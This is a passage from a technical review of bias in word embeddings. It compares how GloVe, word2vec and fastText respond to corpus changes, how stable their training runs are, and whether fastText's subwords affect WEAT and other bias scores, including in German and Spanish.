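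The starting scores in these two papers are hard to reconcile. For the same Wikipedia articles, the same word lists and apparently the same settings, Brunet and colleagues report 0.957 for science and arts and 0.108 for instruments and weapons, while McGovern reports 0.577 and 1.04. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, since the gap for instruments and weapons is more than four times the standard deviation that Brunet and colleagues measured. McGovern does not discuss the discrepancy. The changes in score within each paper are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

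### Which articles mattered

Most of the 50 most influential newspaper articles made intuitive sense. An article about the "glass ceiling" for women in astronomy reduced the association of science with men, as did interviews with female doctors and scientists. The articles that increased it were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries of astronomers. One exception was a guide to events on Long Island, which increased the association even though it mentioned an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group.

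Some of the most influential articles contained none of the 16 science and arts words in the test, but did contain synonyms of them and some of the male or female test words. Since the method updates only the test words that an article contains, these articles must have acted through words like *he* and *her*. A developer who looked only for articles that mention *he* near *physics* would miss them, even in GloVe, which gives each word a separate vector.

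Rare words had a disproportionate effect. A large share of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* are the rarest words in their respective lists. When Brunet and colleagues removed documents, rarer test words shifted position more (r² = 0.83 with the logarithm of word frequency). WEAT averages over only eight words per list, so a few articles that shift *astronomy* can change the overall score.

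### Where the shortcut fails for fastText

Fixing the context vectors would also separate the words in skip-gram, whose loss for a word likewise involves only that word's own vector and the context vectors. It does not separate them in fastText. There the parameters are the vectors of the units, and the loss for *astronomy* depends on all 31 of its units at once. If one of them changes, the best value for the others changes too. For any two units g and h, the second derivative is:

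block(g, h) = sum of H(w) over all words w that contain both g and h

H(w) is the block the word would have if it had its own single vector. Two units that occur together in even one word are therefore coupled, and shared units extend the coupling across words. *Teacher* links `her>` to `teac`, *teach* links `teac` to `<tea`, and *team* links `<tea` to `team`. Such chains connect most of the vocabulary, so the Hessian no longer splits into small blocks. A table of two million slots with 200 numbers each has 400 million parameters, and the program would have to handle most of them together.

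The second saving disappears as well. In GloVe, the program can skip any test word that is missing from the document. In fastText, a document can move a test word directly without containing it. The word *astronomy* illustrates how far this goes:

| Word in the removed article | N-grams shared with *astronomy* (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| astronomer | 22 |
| economy | 10 |
| telescope | 0 |

An obituary that uses the word *astronomer* but never *astronomy* would still train 22 of the n-grams in *astronomy*, which seems reasonable because the words are related. But *economy* also shares ten n-grams with *astronomy*, because both end in *-onomy*. Newspapers print many articles about the economy, and each would slightly shift the vector for *astronomy*, one of the most sensitive words in the science list.

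The test words also share n-grams with one another. *Science*, on the science list, and *dance*, on the arts list, share `nce`, `ce>` and `nce>`. *Chemistry* and *poetry* share `try`, `ry>` and `try>`. A training step that moves both words of such a pair in the same direction partly cancels out in WEAT, which measures the difference between the lists. The gendered terms overlap even more, with six of the ten n-grams in *male* also occurring in *female*. Removing text about women will therefore change the vectors on both sides of the comparison.

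In fastText, every known word also has a whole-word row that no other word uses, and this row can compensate for whatever the shared n-grams contribute. If the context vectors stay fixed and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, *astronomy* will end up with the same vector it would have had without n-grams. Articles about the economy would then have no direct effect on that vector.

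In practice, training stops well before that point. fastText makes five passes through the text by default, whereas Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe on the newspaper corpus for 150 rounds. With so few passes, a rare word's whole-word row gets far fewer updates than a common word's, so the rare word's vector depends more on n-grams trained on other words.

Influence functions face a more basic obstacle than the size of the Hessian. They assume that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse, and neither is true for fastText. If we add any vector to `her>` and subtract it from the whole-word rows of *her*, *teacher* and every other known word that contains `her>`, all the word vectors stay the same (leaving collisions aside), so the loss is flat in that direction. A standard remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes it invertible,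 but the method would still assume that training had reached a minimum. A good method for fastText would have to follow the updates that the program actually makes.

A developer can still predict some effects of a corpus change. Removing articles about male scientists, for example, will probably weaken the association of science with men in fastText. The derivation shows only that the exact estimate for GloVe depends on a separation that fastText lacks. It doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy, which could be small for common words.

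### An experiment with the word *he*

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) made a corpus change that ideally would not affect measured bias. They deleted randomly chosen sentences containing *he* from the English Wikipedia, which had about 1.2 billion words. This reduced the occurrences of *he* from about 12 million to one million, 100,000 and 10,000 in three smaller versions of the corpus. *She* became only slightly rarer, dropping from 3.5 to 3.3 million occurrences.

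Because the deletions were random, they changed how often *he* appears but left it in roughly the same mix of contexts. Valentini and colleagues then measured the gender bias of 4,384 words as each word's cosine similarity with *she* minus its cosine similarity with *he*, and grouped the words by how common they are.

The three algorithms reacted differently:

- In skip-gram, common words shifted towards *she* as *he* became rarer, while the bias of other words stayed about the same.
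- In fastText, words in every frequency band shifted towards *she*. When *he* was rare enough, all words came out as female.
- In GloVe, the distortion was strongest. Common words shifted towards *she* and rare words towards *he*, so that *war* and *battle* could look more female than *hostess*.

Valentini and colleagues saw similar effects when they compared *African* with *European* and *rich* with *poor*. They also trained embeddings on a version of Wikipedia with its words in random order. The cosines between words still depended on how common the words were, even though shuffling had removed any real associations. A bias score therefore partly measures word frequency. A developer who removes sentences about men to reduce bias also makes *he* rarer, and this alone can change the score.

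Subwords could plausibly explain why the shift in fastText affects all words. Of the four units of *he*, `<he>` and the whole-word row belong only to that word, so they lose nearly all their training when the sentences are removed. The other two, `<he` and `he>`, keep most of theirs because they also occur in words such as *head* and *the*. As *he* becomes rarer, its vector should depend more on these other words, which would change its cosine with both common and rare words.

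Rettenmeier's master's thesis, *Word Embeddings* (2020), provides some indirect support. Rettenmeier trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on randomly resampled versions of Wikipedia in seven languages. In word2vec and GloVe, resampling changed the vectors of rare words more than those of common words. In fastText, a word's frequency made no difference to how much its vector changed. Rettenmeier suspects this is because of subwords. A rare word in fastText would get much of its training from other words, so the amount would not depend directly on how often the word itself occurs.

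The evidence against the subword explanation comes from the reverse experiment. When Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing *she* instead of those containing *he*, skip-gram again shifted for common words and GloVe again had the largest distortion, but fastText behaved differently from before. They write that they have "no hypothesis about the reason for this discrepancy". Subwords might explain it, since *she* has seven units and *he* has four, but nobody has worked out what pattern this should produce.

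The training method may also confound the comparison. Valentini and colleagues trained both skip-gram and fastText with the Gensim library, but they don't say which method they used for fastText, and Gensim's default is CBOW. If they used CBOW, the two models differ in more than their subwords. The experiment shows that fastText responds differently to a change in word frequency, but it doesn't show whether subwords are the reason. Training fastText twice with the same settings, once with n-grams and once without, would test this.

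### Is fastText less reproducible?

Training starts from random vectors and draws random words as negative examples, so two runs on the same text give different embeddings. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured this in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* by comparing a word's ten nearest neighbours in different runs. For the word *international*, word2vec models trained on arts articles from the *New York Times* shared only four of the ten on average. Wendlandt and colleagues found GloVe more stable than word2vec and did not test fastText.

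Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, compared fastText with word2vec and GloVe and found fastText the most stable. They trained the algorithms on four collections of 41 to 49 million words each: Wikipedia articles, news, song lyrics and parliamentary proceedings. In one test, they varied the number of passes through the text and compared pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting point. About 90% of fastText's nearest neighbours were the same in both runs. For word2vec and GloVe, the figure was still below 60% after 30 passes.

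fastText's WEAT scores were just as steady. Borah and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on the Wikipedia articles and recorded the lowest and highest score:

| Comparison | fastText | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.15 to 1.17 | 1.25 to 1.37 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Maths and arts, gender | 0.84 to 0.86 | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Science and arts, gender | 1.08 to 1.09 | 1.22 to 1.28 | 0.29 to 0.42 |
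| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 1.16 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Mental and physical illness, permanence | −0.94 to −0.93 | 1.34 to 1.43 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Across all eight comparisons, fastText's scores never varied by more than 0.03, while word2vec's varied by up to 0.24 and GloVe's by up to 0.29. Three runs are few, but the contrast is clear. This stability makes it easier to measure the effect of a corpus change by retraining fastText. If removing some articles lowers a fastText score by 0.1, the change is unlikely to come from the random start, whereas in word2vec it easily could.

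In the last row of the table, however, which covers mental and physical illness, fastText gave almost the same score every time, with the opposite sign from the GloVe and word2vec scores. Borah and colleagues do not explain this. No one could have predicted it from the training text and the other two algorithms' results, and repeating the training would only have confirmed it.

Spelling may partly explain why fastText's neighbours are so stable. Words that share many n-grams have similar vectors in every run, whatever the random start, because their vectors are built partly from the same n-gram vectors. A word's nearest neighbours in fastText are often words with similar spelling, like *gearing* for *gearshift*. Borah and colleagues found that fastText's agreement fell slightly when they compared longer lists of neighbours, while that of the other two algorithms rose. This fits the spelling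 explanation, since fastText's closest neighbours seem to be the most stable.

Rettenmeier reached a different conclusion with a different measure. Instead of comparing lists of neighbours, Rettenmeier compared the cosines of a large sample of word pairs between two runs. The figures below give the typical (root-mean-square) change in cosine for the Czech Wikipedia, calculated from the thesis, which reports half these values:

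| What differed between the runs | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random choices in training | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Also the order of the documents | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Also which documents were in the sample | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.051 |

On unchanged text, fastText was the least stable of the three in all seven languages. Part of the disagreement with Borah and colleagues may come from the settings. Rettenmeier raised fastText's initial step size above the default, which could make the runs differ more, and used skip-gram for word2vec where Borah and colleagues used CBOW. The measures of stability also differ. A list of neighbours stays the same when all the cosines shift a little, as long as the closest words have much higher cosines than the rest. Rettenmeier shows that the overlap between two lists depends almost entirely on such gaps, and so argues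 that overlap is a poor measure of stability.

The WEAT scores are more relevant to bias, and fastText's were steady. WEAT averages over many pairs of words, so small random shifts in the cosines tend to cancel out.

The bottom row of the table is more relevant to corpus changes, because Rettenmeier drew the documents for each run at random with replacement, leaving some out and repeating others. This time fastText changed the least of the three, again in all seven languages. After subtracting the variation that was present anyway, Rettenmeier found that the choice of documents affected fastText about 60% as much as it affected word2vec and 40% as much as it affected GloVe.

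If this also holds for documents that a developer picks deliberately, removing biased articles from the corpus would change fastText less than word2vec. That would fit Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' suggestion that fastText is harder to debias, and Lauscher and Glavaš's suggestion that it picks up less bias from its text in the first place. But random resampling mostly preserves the associations in a corpus, whereas removing the 10,000 most biased articles is meant to change them. Rettenmeier also measured how far the vectors moved overall, and a small movement along the gender direction can affect the WEAT score more than a large one elsewhere.

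## Are subword embeddings less biased to begin with?

The suggestion that fastText resists bias comes from a comparison of four algorithms by Lauscher and Glavaš. They made embeddings from the English Wikipedia with CBOW, GloVe, fastText and Dict2vec, a program that also learns from dictionary definitions, and ran the WEAT tests on each. These are the effect sizes, where "n.s." marks a result that was not significant at the 5% level:

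| WEAT test | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | Dict2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| 2. Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| 3. European- and African-American names, pleasantness | −0.28 n.s. | 1.16 | −0.09 n.s. | – |
| 4. As test 3, with other names | −0.35 n.s. | 1.36 | −0.17 n.s. | – |
| 5. As test 4, with other pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.36 n.s. | 1.40 | −0.18 n.s. | – |
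| 6. Male and female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 | – |
| 7. Maths and arts, gender | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| 8. Science and arts, gender | 0.39 n.s. | 1.28 n.s. | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 9. Physical and mental illness, permanence | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| 10. Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.09 n.s. | 1.17 | −0.61 n.s. | – |

Dict2vec has no scores on five of the tests because its vocabulary lacks most of the names. The "n.s." for GloVe on test 8 is probably a misprint, since Lauscher and Glavaš describe GloVe as biased on every test and report the same score elsewhere without the mark.

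On three tests, GloVe associates European-American names with pleasant words much more strongly than it does African-American names, with effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40. fastText's scores on the same tests are close to zero. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that relying on spelling "may make FASTTEXT more resilient to biases stemming from distributional signal", meaning biases learned from which words occur together. Co-occurrence would have less influence on a word's vector because spelling determines part of it.

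The idea is plausible for names. *Jamel*, one of the African-American names in test 3, shares six of its 14 n-grams with *James* but only three with *Jamal*. If *Jamel* is rare in the training text, much of its vector will come from n-grams that the program trained on *James* and other common words. Names share n-grams regardless of which group they belong to, so the n-grams could make the groups' vectors more similar.

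### The same result without subwords

CBOW has no subwords, yet its scores on the three racial tests are also slightly negative and not significant. Something other than spelling can therefore produce the result Lauscher and Glavaš wanted to explain. They note that CBOW shows significant bias on even fewer tests than fastText (five versus six), but they don't discuss what this means for their explanation.

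On each of tests 1, 2 and 6 to 9, fastText has a higher effect size than both GloVe and CBOW. Its average over these six tests is 1.56, compared with 1.40 for GloVe and 1.26 for CBOW. The six include all three gender tests, so fastText looks like the most biased of the three algorithms on gender.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later cited the suggestion as a reason fastText and word2vec might acquire and encode bias differently. The most noticeable gap in the table is between GloVe and the other two algorithms on names, and the table doesn't support the stronger claim that fastText is less biased than word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also used the skip-gram form of word2vec, which Lauscher and Glavaš did not test.

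Some gaps in the table, such as 1.30 against 1.28 on test 8, are too small to interpret. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) describes 10,000 simulated WEAT tests in which seemingly large effect sizes were not unusual, even though the groups had no real difference. One reason is that WEAT averages each word's cosines and then divides by the spread of those averages, which is smaller than the spread of the cosines. In the repeated runs by Borah and colleagues, fastText also scored above word2vec on the tests for flowers, maths and science, but below GloVe. Its lead over CBOW is therefore better supported than its lead over GloVe.

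Even the comparison with CBOW doesn't isolate the effect of subwords. Lauscher and Glavaš give no training settings, and fastText can train with either skip-gram or CBOW. If they used skip-gram, that could account for some of fastText's higher scores.

Word frequency is one possible reason GloVe stands out on names. Valentini and colleagues found that GloVe gives random pairs of words moderate to high cosines when the two words are about equally common, and low cosines when they are not. Skip-gram and fastText did not show this pattern. If the European-American names are more common in Wikipedia than the African-American ones, and the pleasant words are more common than the unpleasant ones, GloVe would place the European-American names closer to the pleasant words even if Wikipedia's editors wrote about both groups in the same way.

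Nobody seems to have checked this explanation on the name tests. One could do so by training GloVe on Wikipedia with its words shuffled, as Valentini and colleagues did for other purposes, and running tests 3 to 5. Any score clearly above zero would have to come from frequency. Valentini and colleagues also suggest choosing comparison words with similar average frequencies, which would mean revising the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

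### What would dilution do to a WEAT score?

Another problem with the conjecture is that the effect size *d* is a poor way to detect dilution. It ignores the absolute size of the associations, so it would stay the same if spelling multiplied every word's association s(w) by the same factor *k*. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) describe an extreme case where each target set contains only one word and *d* is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities are.

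Spelling could lower *d* only by affecting words unequally. Let the new association of a word be k × s(w) + e(w), where e(w) is the part that comes from spelling. If e(w) varies from word to word but has nothing to do with the stereotype, it leaves the difference between the two groups alone and adds to the spread within them:

new d = k × (difference in means) / √(k² × variance of s + variance of e)

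The four occupations from the first WEAT example show the difference between the two cases. The last column adds invented spelling effects of 0.06, −0.06, 0.02 and −0.02 to the halved scores:

| | Original | Halved | Halved, plus spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| programmer | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| nurse | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| librarian | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
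| Test statistic S | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effect size d | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.41 |

So if fastText had lower effect sizes than other algorithms, the likely reason would be noise from spelling, not a general weakening of bias. Such noise should lower *d* on most tests, but in the Wikipedia comparison fastText has the highest *d* of the three main algorithms on six of the ten tests.

A narrower version of the conjecture, limited to rare names, fits the results better but is no better established than the original. Rare words depend more on their n-grams, so spelling might blur the associations of rare names but not those of common words. FastText does score highest on test 6, which uses common first names such as *Paul* and *Lisa*. But CBOW also scores high on test 6 and shows nothing significant on the racial tests.

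The statistic S reflects dilution, since it halves in both columns, but it is hard to compare between embeddings. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the largest possible value of a word's score depends on the attribute vectors. The effect size *d* has a fixed scale, but it can be zero when individual words are strongly biased. For example, if each target set contains one word strongly associated with pleasant terms and one equally strongly associated with unpleasant terms, the averages match and *d* is zero.

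For this reason, *The SAME score* (2022) treats high effect sizes as a reliable sign of bias but warns that "low effect sizes are not that meaningful", and concludes that WEAT alone is not enough to compare embeddings. fastText's near-zero scores mean that WEAT found no consistent difference between the two groups of names. Particular names could still have strong associations, and both groups could still tend to be near unpleasant words.

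### Fifteen sets of downloadable vectors

*An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Sesari, Hort and Sarro, 2022) appears to offer broader support for fastText. It compared 15 publicly available sets of vectors (ten from GloVe, four from fastText and one from word2vec). It used four measures of bias to give each set 12 scores, and a fastText set was the least biased on eight of them.

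Seven of the scores are WEAT tests (3 to 8 and 10), and one is Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias. Three come from SemBias, a test with 440 questions. Each question has four word pairs: one that is gendered by definition (*waiter* and *waitress*), one stereotype (*doctor* and *nurse*) and two unrelated pairs (such as *dog* and *cat*). The program picks the pair whose difference is most similar to *he* minus *she*, which ideally is always the pair gendered by definition. The last score is the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which ranks occupations by their similarity to male names and again by their similarity to female names. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so 1 means they are identical.

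The eight wins overlap a good deal. They include the three tests on African-American names and the three SemBias scores, which are shares of the same 440 answers and add up to 100%. Sesari and colleagues also misread the ECT. They define 1 as the ideal but count the lowest score, 0.692 for a fastText set, as the least biased, although by their definition it is the most biased of the 15. The abstract's figure of eight is correct if higher ECT scores are better, but their reading in the results would make it nine.

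The main weakness of the comparison is that the vectors were trained on different text. The word2vec set was trained on Google News. The GloVe sets were trained on tweets, on Wikipedia combined with a newswire archive, or on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Two of the fastText sets were trained on Common Crawl and two on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and other web text.

The training text can affect bias more than the algorithm does. Among GloVe sets with 300 numbers per word, direct bias was 0.004 for the set trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and 0.627 for one of the sets trained on Common Crawl. All the fastText and word2vec scores lie between these two. Lauscher and Glavaš also trained GloVe on several kinds of text, and its effect size on test 7 (maths and arts) was 1.2 for Wikipedia but −0.2 for tweets. This may explain why Sesari and colleagues found the lowest scores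 on tests 7 and 8 in GloVe vectors trained on tweets.

The sets also differ in vector length. On test 3, the score for the GloVe sets trained on tweets fell from 3.75 with 25 numbers per word to 1.67 with 200. All the fastText sets have 300 numbers per word, while seven of the ten GloVe sets have fewer. This helps fastText score lower than the average GloVe set, though the three GloVe sets with 300 numbers still score higher than fastText on all three racial tests.

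Sesari and colleagues' WEAT scores are also absolute values of S rather than effect sizes, so they depend on how much the cosines in each embedding vary. On test 6, fastText has the lowest S in their comparison (0.43) but the highest effect size in Lauscher and Glavaš's (*d* = 1.83). Both results are possible if fastText's cosines vary little from word to word, because even a small difference would then separate male from female names cleanly. Whether fastText counts as less biased on this test therefore depends on whether one uses S or *d*.

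### The same vectors with and without subwords

Sesari and colleagues' results contain a better comparison, which they do not analyse separately. Facebook released a version with subwords and a version without for each of its two collections of text. Lower scores mean less bias in this table, except for the ECT:

| Score | Common Crawl, no subwords | Common Crawl, subwords | Wikipedia and news, no subwords | Wikipedia and news, subwords |
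|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3 (race) | 0.639 | 0.902 | 0.556 | 0.428 |
| Test 4 (race) | 0.328 | 0.387 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Test 5 (race) | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.224 | 0.304 |
| Test 6 (gender) | 0.505 | 0.432 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Test 7 (gender) | 0.221 | 0.268 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Test 8 (gender) | 0.301 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.110 |
| Test 10 (age) | 0.326 | 0.214 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| SemBias, share of stereotypes | 0.050 | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
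| Direct bias | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| ECT (higher is better) | 0.692 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.744 |

With subwords, the Common Crawl vectors are less biased on five of these ten scores, and the Wikipedia and news vectors are less biased on eight. Tests 6, 8 and 10 and direct bias improve in both collections, which is some evidence for the conjecture. On the racial tests, which inspired the conjecture, bias increases in the Common Crawl vectors and the results are mixed for the Wikipedia and news vectors.

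If n-grams caused fastText's low scores on African-American names, removing them should bring the scores closer to GloVe's. But in the columns without subwords, the scores on tests 3 to 5 range from 0.22 to 0.64, compared with 0.85 to 1.86 for the GloVe sets of the same length. The word2vec vectors also score low, at 0.34 to 0.45. Lauscher and Glavaš found the same split between GloVe and the other two algorithms on Wikipedia, and here it appears in vectors that the fastText program made without n-grams.

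The results on SemBias are similar. The Common Crawl version without subwords picked the definitional pair in 92.5% of questions, against 86.8% for the version with them, even though n-grams might be expected to help a program recognise gendered pairs that share much of their spelling, such as *waiter* and *waitress*.

Each column comes from a single trained embedding, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Sesari and colleagues also don't say whether Facebook kept every other setting the same between the two versions. They recommend retraining the models on identical text.

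They mention one earlier study that trained its models on identical text. In a separate 2019 paper on debiasing, Lauscher, Glavaš and two colleagues trained CBOW, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia and found fastText more biased than GloVe on both test 8 and the ECT. Two other studies in their review found fastText less biased, at least for some kinds of bias, but both used downloaded vectors, so the training text again differed between models.

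### A wider range of words

In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) tested seven sets of downloaded vectors (four from GloVe, two from fastText and one from word2vec) using far more words than WEAT does. Rozado drew a line between two groups, such as names popular among African-Americans and names popular among white Americans, and projected 3,623 words from a standard list of positive and negative terms onto it. The bias score is the correlation between the words' positions on the line and their positive or negative labels.

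Most of the seven models associated African-American names with negative terms. Their overall patterns of association, across gender, age, religion, class and other categories, were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Four of the seven are GloVe models, so the result for names could in principle be specific to GloVe. But agreement among those four can't account for most of the average correlation, because 14 of the 21 possible pairs of models combine two different algorithms.

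This makes it less likely that fastText has a very different set of biases from the other algorithms. It doesn't show whether fastText's biases are weaker, because a correlation, like the WEAT effect size, stays the same if every association in one model is half as strong as in another. Rozado credits subwords for the two fastText sets' good performance on analogies, but doesn't specify whether these sets were the versions with subwords.

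Contrary to the usual account, most models associated *female* terms with positive words more strongly than *male* terms. Rozado did confirm that words like *programmer* and *engineer* lie closer to male terms, but so do *janitor*, *beggar* and *murderer*. When Rozado replaced the long list with WEAT's 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, the association between gender and positive words disappeared. A ranking of algorithms based on WEAT's short lists could therefore change if different words were used.

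### Two comparisons on identical text

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained GloVe, CBOW, skip-gram and fastText on the same tweets. Friedman and colleagues made a separate embedding for each American state and for Washington, D.C. They measured how strongly certain groups of words leaned towards women in each one, and compared this with official statistics. The figures below are R², the share of the variation between states that the word associations account for:

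| Words and statistic | skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats; pay gap | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Crime; women in state legislatures | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Science and technology; women's share of maths and computing degrees | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

fastText used the skip-gram method here, with the same window and vector length as plain skip-gram, so the first and last columns come close to a test of subwords. fastText's associations followed the real gaps less closely in all three rows. Dilution could explain this, because n-grams connect the same words in every state regardless of what people there write.

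However, all three rows are combinations that had already shown a correlation, and Friedman and colleagues used skip-gram for their main experiments, so the selection favours skip-gram over the other methods. In the first row, switching from skip-gram to CBOW lowers R² as much as adding subwords does, which is another reason not to conclude much from a comparison between CBOW and fastText. R² measures how well differences between states match the statistics, not how much bias there is, so it would be zero if every state's embedding were equally and extremely biased.

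The other comparison is in Chinese. In *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings*, Jiao and Luo (2021) trained ordinary CBOW and a version that adds character vectors on the same 375 million words of online news, with the same settings. The second version represents each context word as an equal mix of its own vector and the average of its characters' vectors. Jiao and Luo then projected the vectors of 466 adjectives onto the difference between the vectors of the words for *he* and *she*, and compared the results with ratings from 116 people.

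Adding characters made little difference. It raised the overall correlation with the human ratings from 0.489 to 0.503. For adjectives that people considered feminine, the correlation fell from 0.673 to 0.628, and for masculine ones it was close to zero in both versions. Jiao and Luo read the overall rise as a sign that characters capture gender bias more precisely and the fall for feminine adjectives as a possible drawback, but each version was trained only once, so neither change is large enough to mean much.

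The analogy to fastText is also loose. Chinese characters usually have meanings, some of them gendered. The first character of *xianjing* ("demure"), for example, means "refined" and mostly describes women. English n-grams like `her` in *teacher* have no such meaning. Another difference is that Jiao and Luo's model uses characters to represent the context words, whereas fastText's skip-gram uses n-grams only for the target word.

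### The missing control

A direct test would be to train fastText twice on the same text with the same settings, once normally and once with the maximum n-gram length set to zero. The second run is plain skip-gram (or CBOW) in the same program, so any consistent difference in bias must come from the n-grams. Nobody appears to have published bias scores from this experiment.

Training each version several times would show whether a difference exceeds the random variation. The results should include S and the spread of the cosines as well as *d*. If n-grams weaken all associations equally, S will fall and *d* won't change, but if they add noise, *d* will fall too. Results for individual words could be used to test the narrower conjecture that n-grams affect rare names such as *Jamel* more than common ones such as *Paul*.

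A third version could give each word the n-grams of another randomly chosen word of the same length. This would keep the parameter sharing but remove its connection to spelling. If bias fell by the same amount, the cause would be the sharing itself, not the "morpho-syntactic signal" that Lauscher and Glavaš had in mind.

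## What happens when spelling itself marks gender?

English spelling rarely shows gender. The ending of *waitress* marks it as female, but *nurse* and *teacher* have no such marking, and *teacher* shares n-grams with *her* only by accident. Some languages have grammatical gender, which assigns every noun to a class. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter. For people, the class usually matches the person's sex, but for objects it is largely arbitrary. The sun is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), and the moon is the other way round.

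Articles and adjectives change form to agree with the noun. In Spanish, the good male nurse is *el buen enfermero* and the good female nurse is *la buena enfermera*. The noun's ending often shows its gender too. Most Spanish nouns in -o are masculine and most in -a are feminine, and German adds -in to many job titles when the person is a woman.

Gender can therefore enter a noun's vector in two ways. The words around the noun, such as *la* and *buena*, affect its vector in any algorithm. The noun's ending affects the vector directly only in an algorithm that uses subwords, such as fastText.

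### A German pair, n-gram by n-gram

*Lehrer* is a male teacher and *Lehrerin* a female one. With n-grams of three to six characters, and ignoring capital letters, the two words break down as follows:

| Where the n-grams occur | Number | N-grams |
|---|---|---|
| In both words | 14 | `<le`, `leh`, `ehr` and so on, up to `lehrer` |
| Only in *Lehrer* | 4 | `er>`, `rer>`, `hrer>`, `ehrer>` |
| Only in *Lehrerin* | 12 | `eri`, `rin`, `in>`, `reri`, `erin`, `rin>`, `hreri`, `rerin`, `erin>`, `ehreri`, `hrerin`, `rerin>` |

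As with *woman* and *man*, the n-grams that both words share cancel if the word vector is a sum. Subtracting *Lehrer* from *Lehrerin* leaves the 12 n-grams found only in *Lehrerin* minus the four found only in *Lehrer*, plus the difference between the two whole-word rows. Six of those 12 also remain after subtracting *Arbeiter* (male worker) from *Arbeiterin* (female worker): `eri`, `rin`, `in>`, `erin`, `rin>` and `erin>`. A gender direction computed from such pairs therefore partly represents the ending -erin.

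These n-grams acquire gender associations from the training text. Each time *Lehrerin* or *Arbeiterin* appears near *sie* ("she"), the vector for `in>` moves towards the context vector of *sie*. Other words with the same ending then receive part of that association. *Glycerin*, a neuter noun, contains all six n-grams above, which make up 22% of its units. The whole-word row can offset this if the word is common enough.

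The masculine form has no comparable marker. The n-gram `er>` also occurs in *Mutter* ("mother"), *Schwester* ("sister") and *Tochter* ("daughter").

Spanish endings work less neatly. fastText's shortest n-grams have three characters and `a>` has only two, so the program never learns a vector for the ending -a by itself. It learns separate vectors for `ra>`, `da>`, `ña>` and so on. *Enfermera* therefore shares `era`, `ra>` and `era>` with *madera* ("wood") but no n-grams with *niña* ("girl"), and *enfermero* shares `ero`, `ro>` and `ero>` with *dinero* ("money"). In vectors that use only five-character n-grams, *enfermera* and *madera* share none either, while *Lehrerin* and *Arbeiterin* still share `erin>`.

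### How much comes from the surrounding words?

Grammatical agreement alone can give nouns for objects a strong gender signal. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained CBOW, which has no subwords, on film subtitles in four languages. They ran WEAT on nouns for objects whose grammatical gender is opposite in German and Spanish. In both languages, masculine nouns were closer to male terms and feminine nouns to female terms, with an effect size of 1.9. The usual test of career and family words gave an effect size of 1.6 in English but no significant result in German or Spanish.

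McCurdy and Serbetçi then lemmatised the text, replacing every word with its dictionary form, so that articles and adjectives no longer showed gender. The association between objects and male or female terms almost disappeared. Their corpora were small, with under three million words per language, but they averaged each result over ten embeddings.

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured how grammatical gender affects the similarity of noun embeddings. They trained word2vecf, a version of word2vec that can treat target words and context words differently, on Wikipedia and compared the cosine similarities of 529 pairs of inanimate nouns. In Italian, the average was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. The gap for the English translations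 of the same pairs was only 0.009. For German, the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 for the English translations.

To remove the effect, Gonen and colleagues changed the context words but not the target words. In Italian they put all context words except nouns into the feminine, and in German they lemmatised them. This removed 92% of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German. The result depended on careful work with each language's grammar. For example, the software gave the Italian words *delle* and *dei* (feminine and masculine forms of "of the") different dictionary forms, which preserved the gender signal until Gonen and colleagues corrected such cases by hand.

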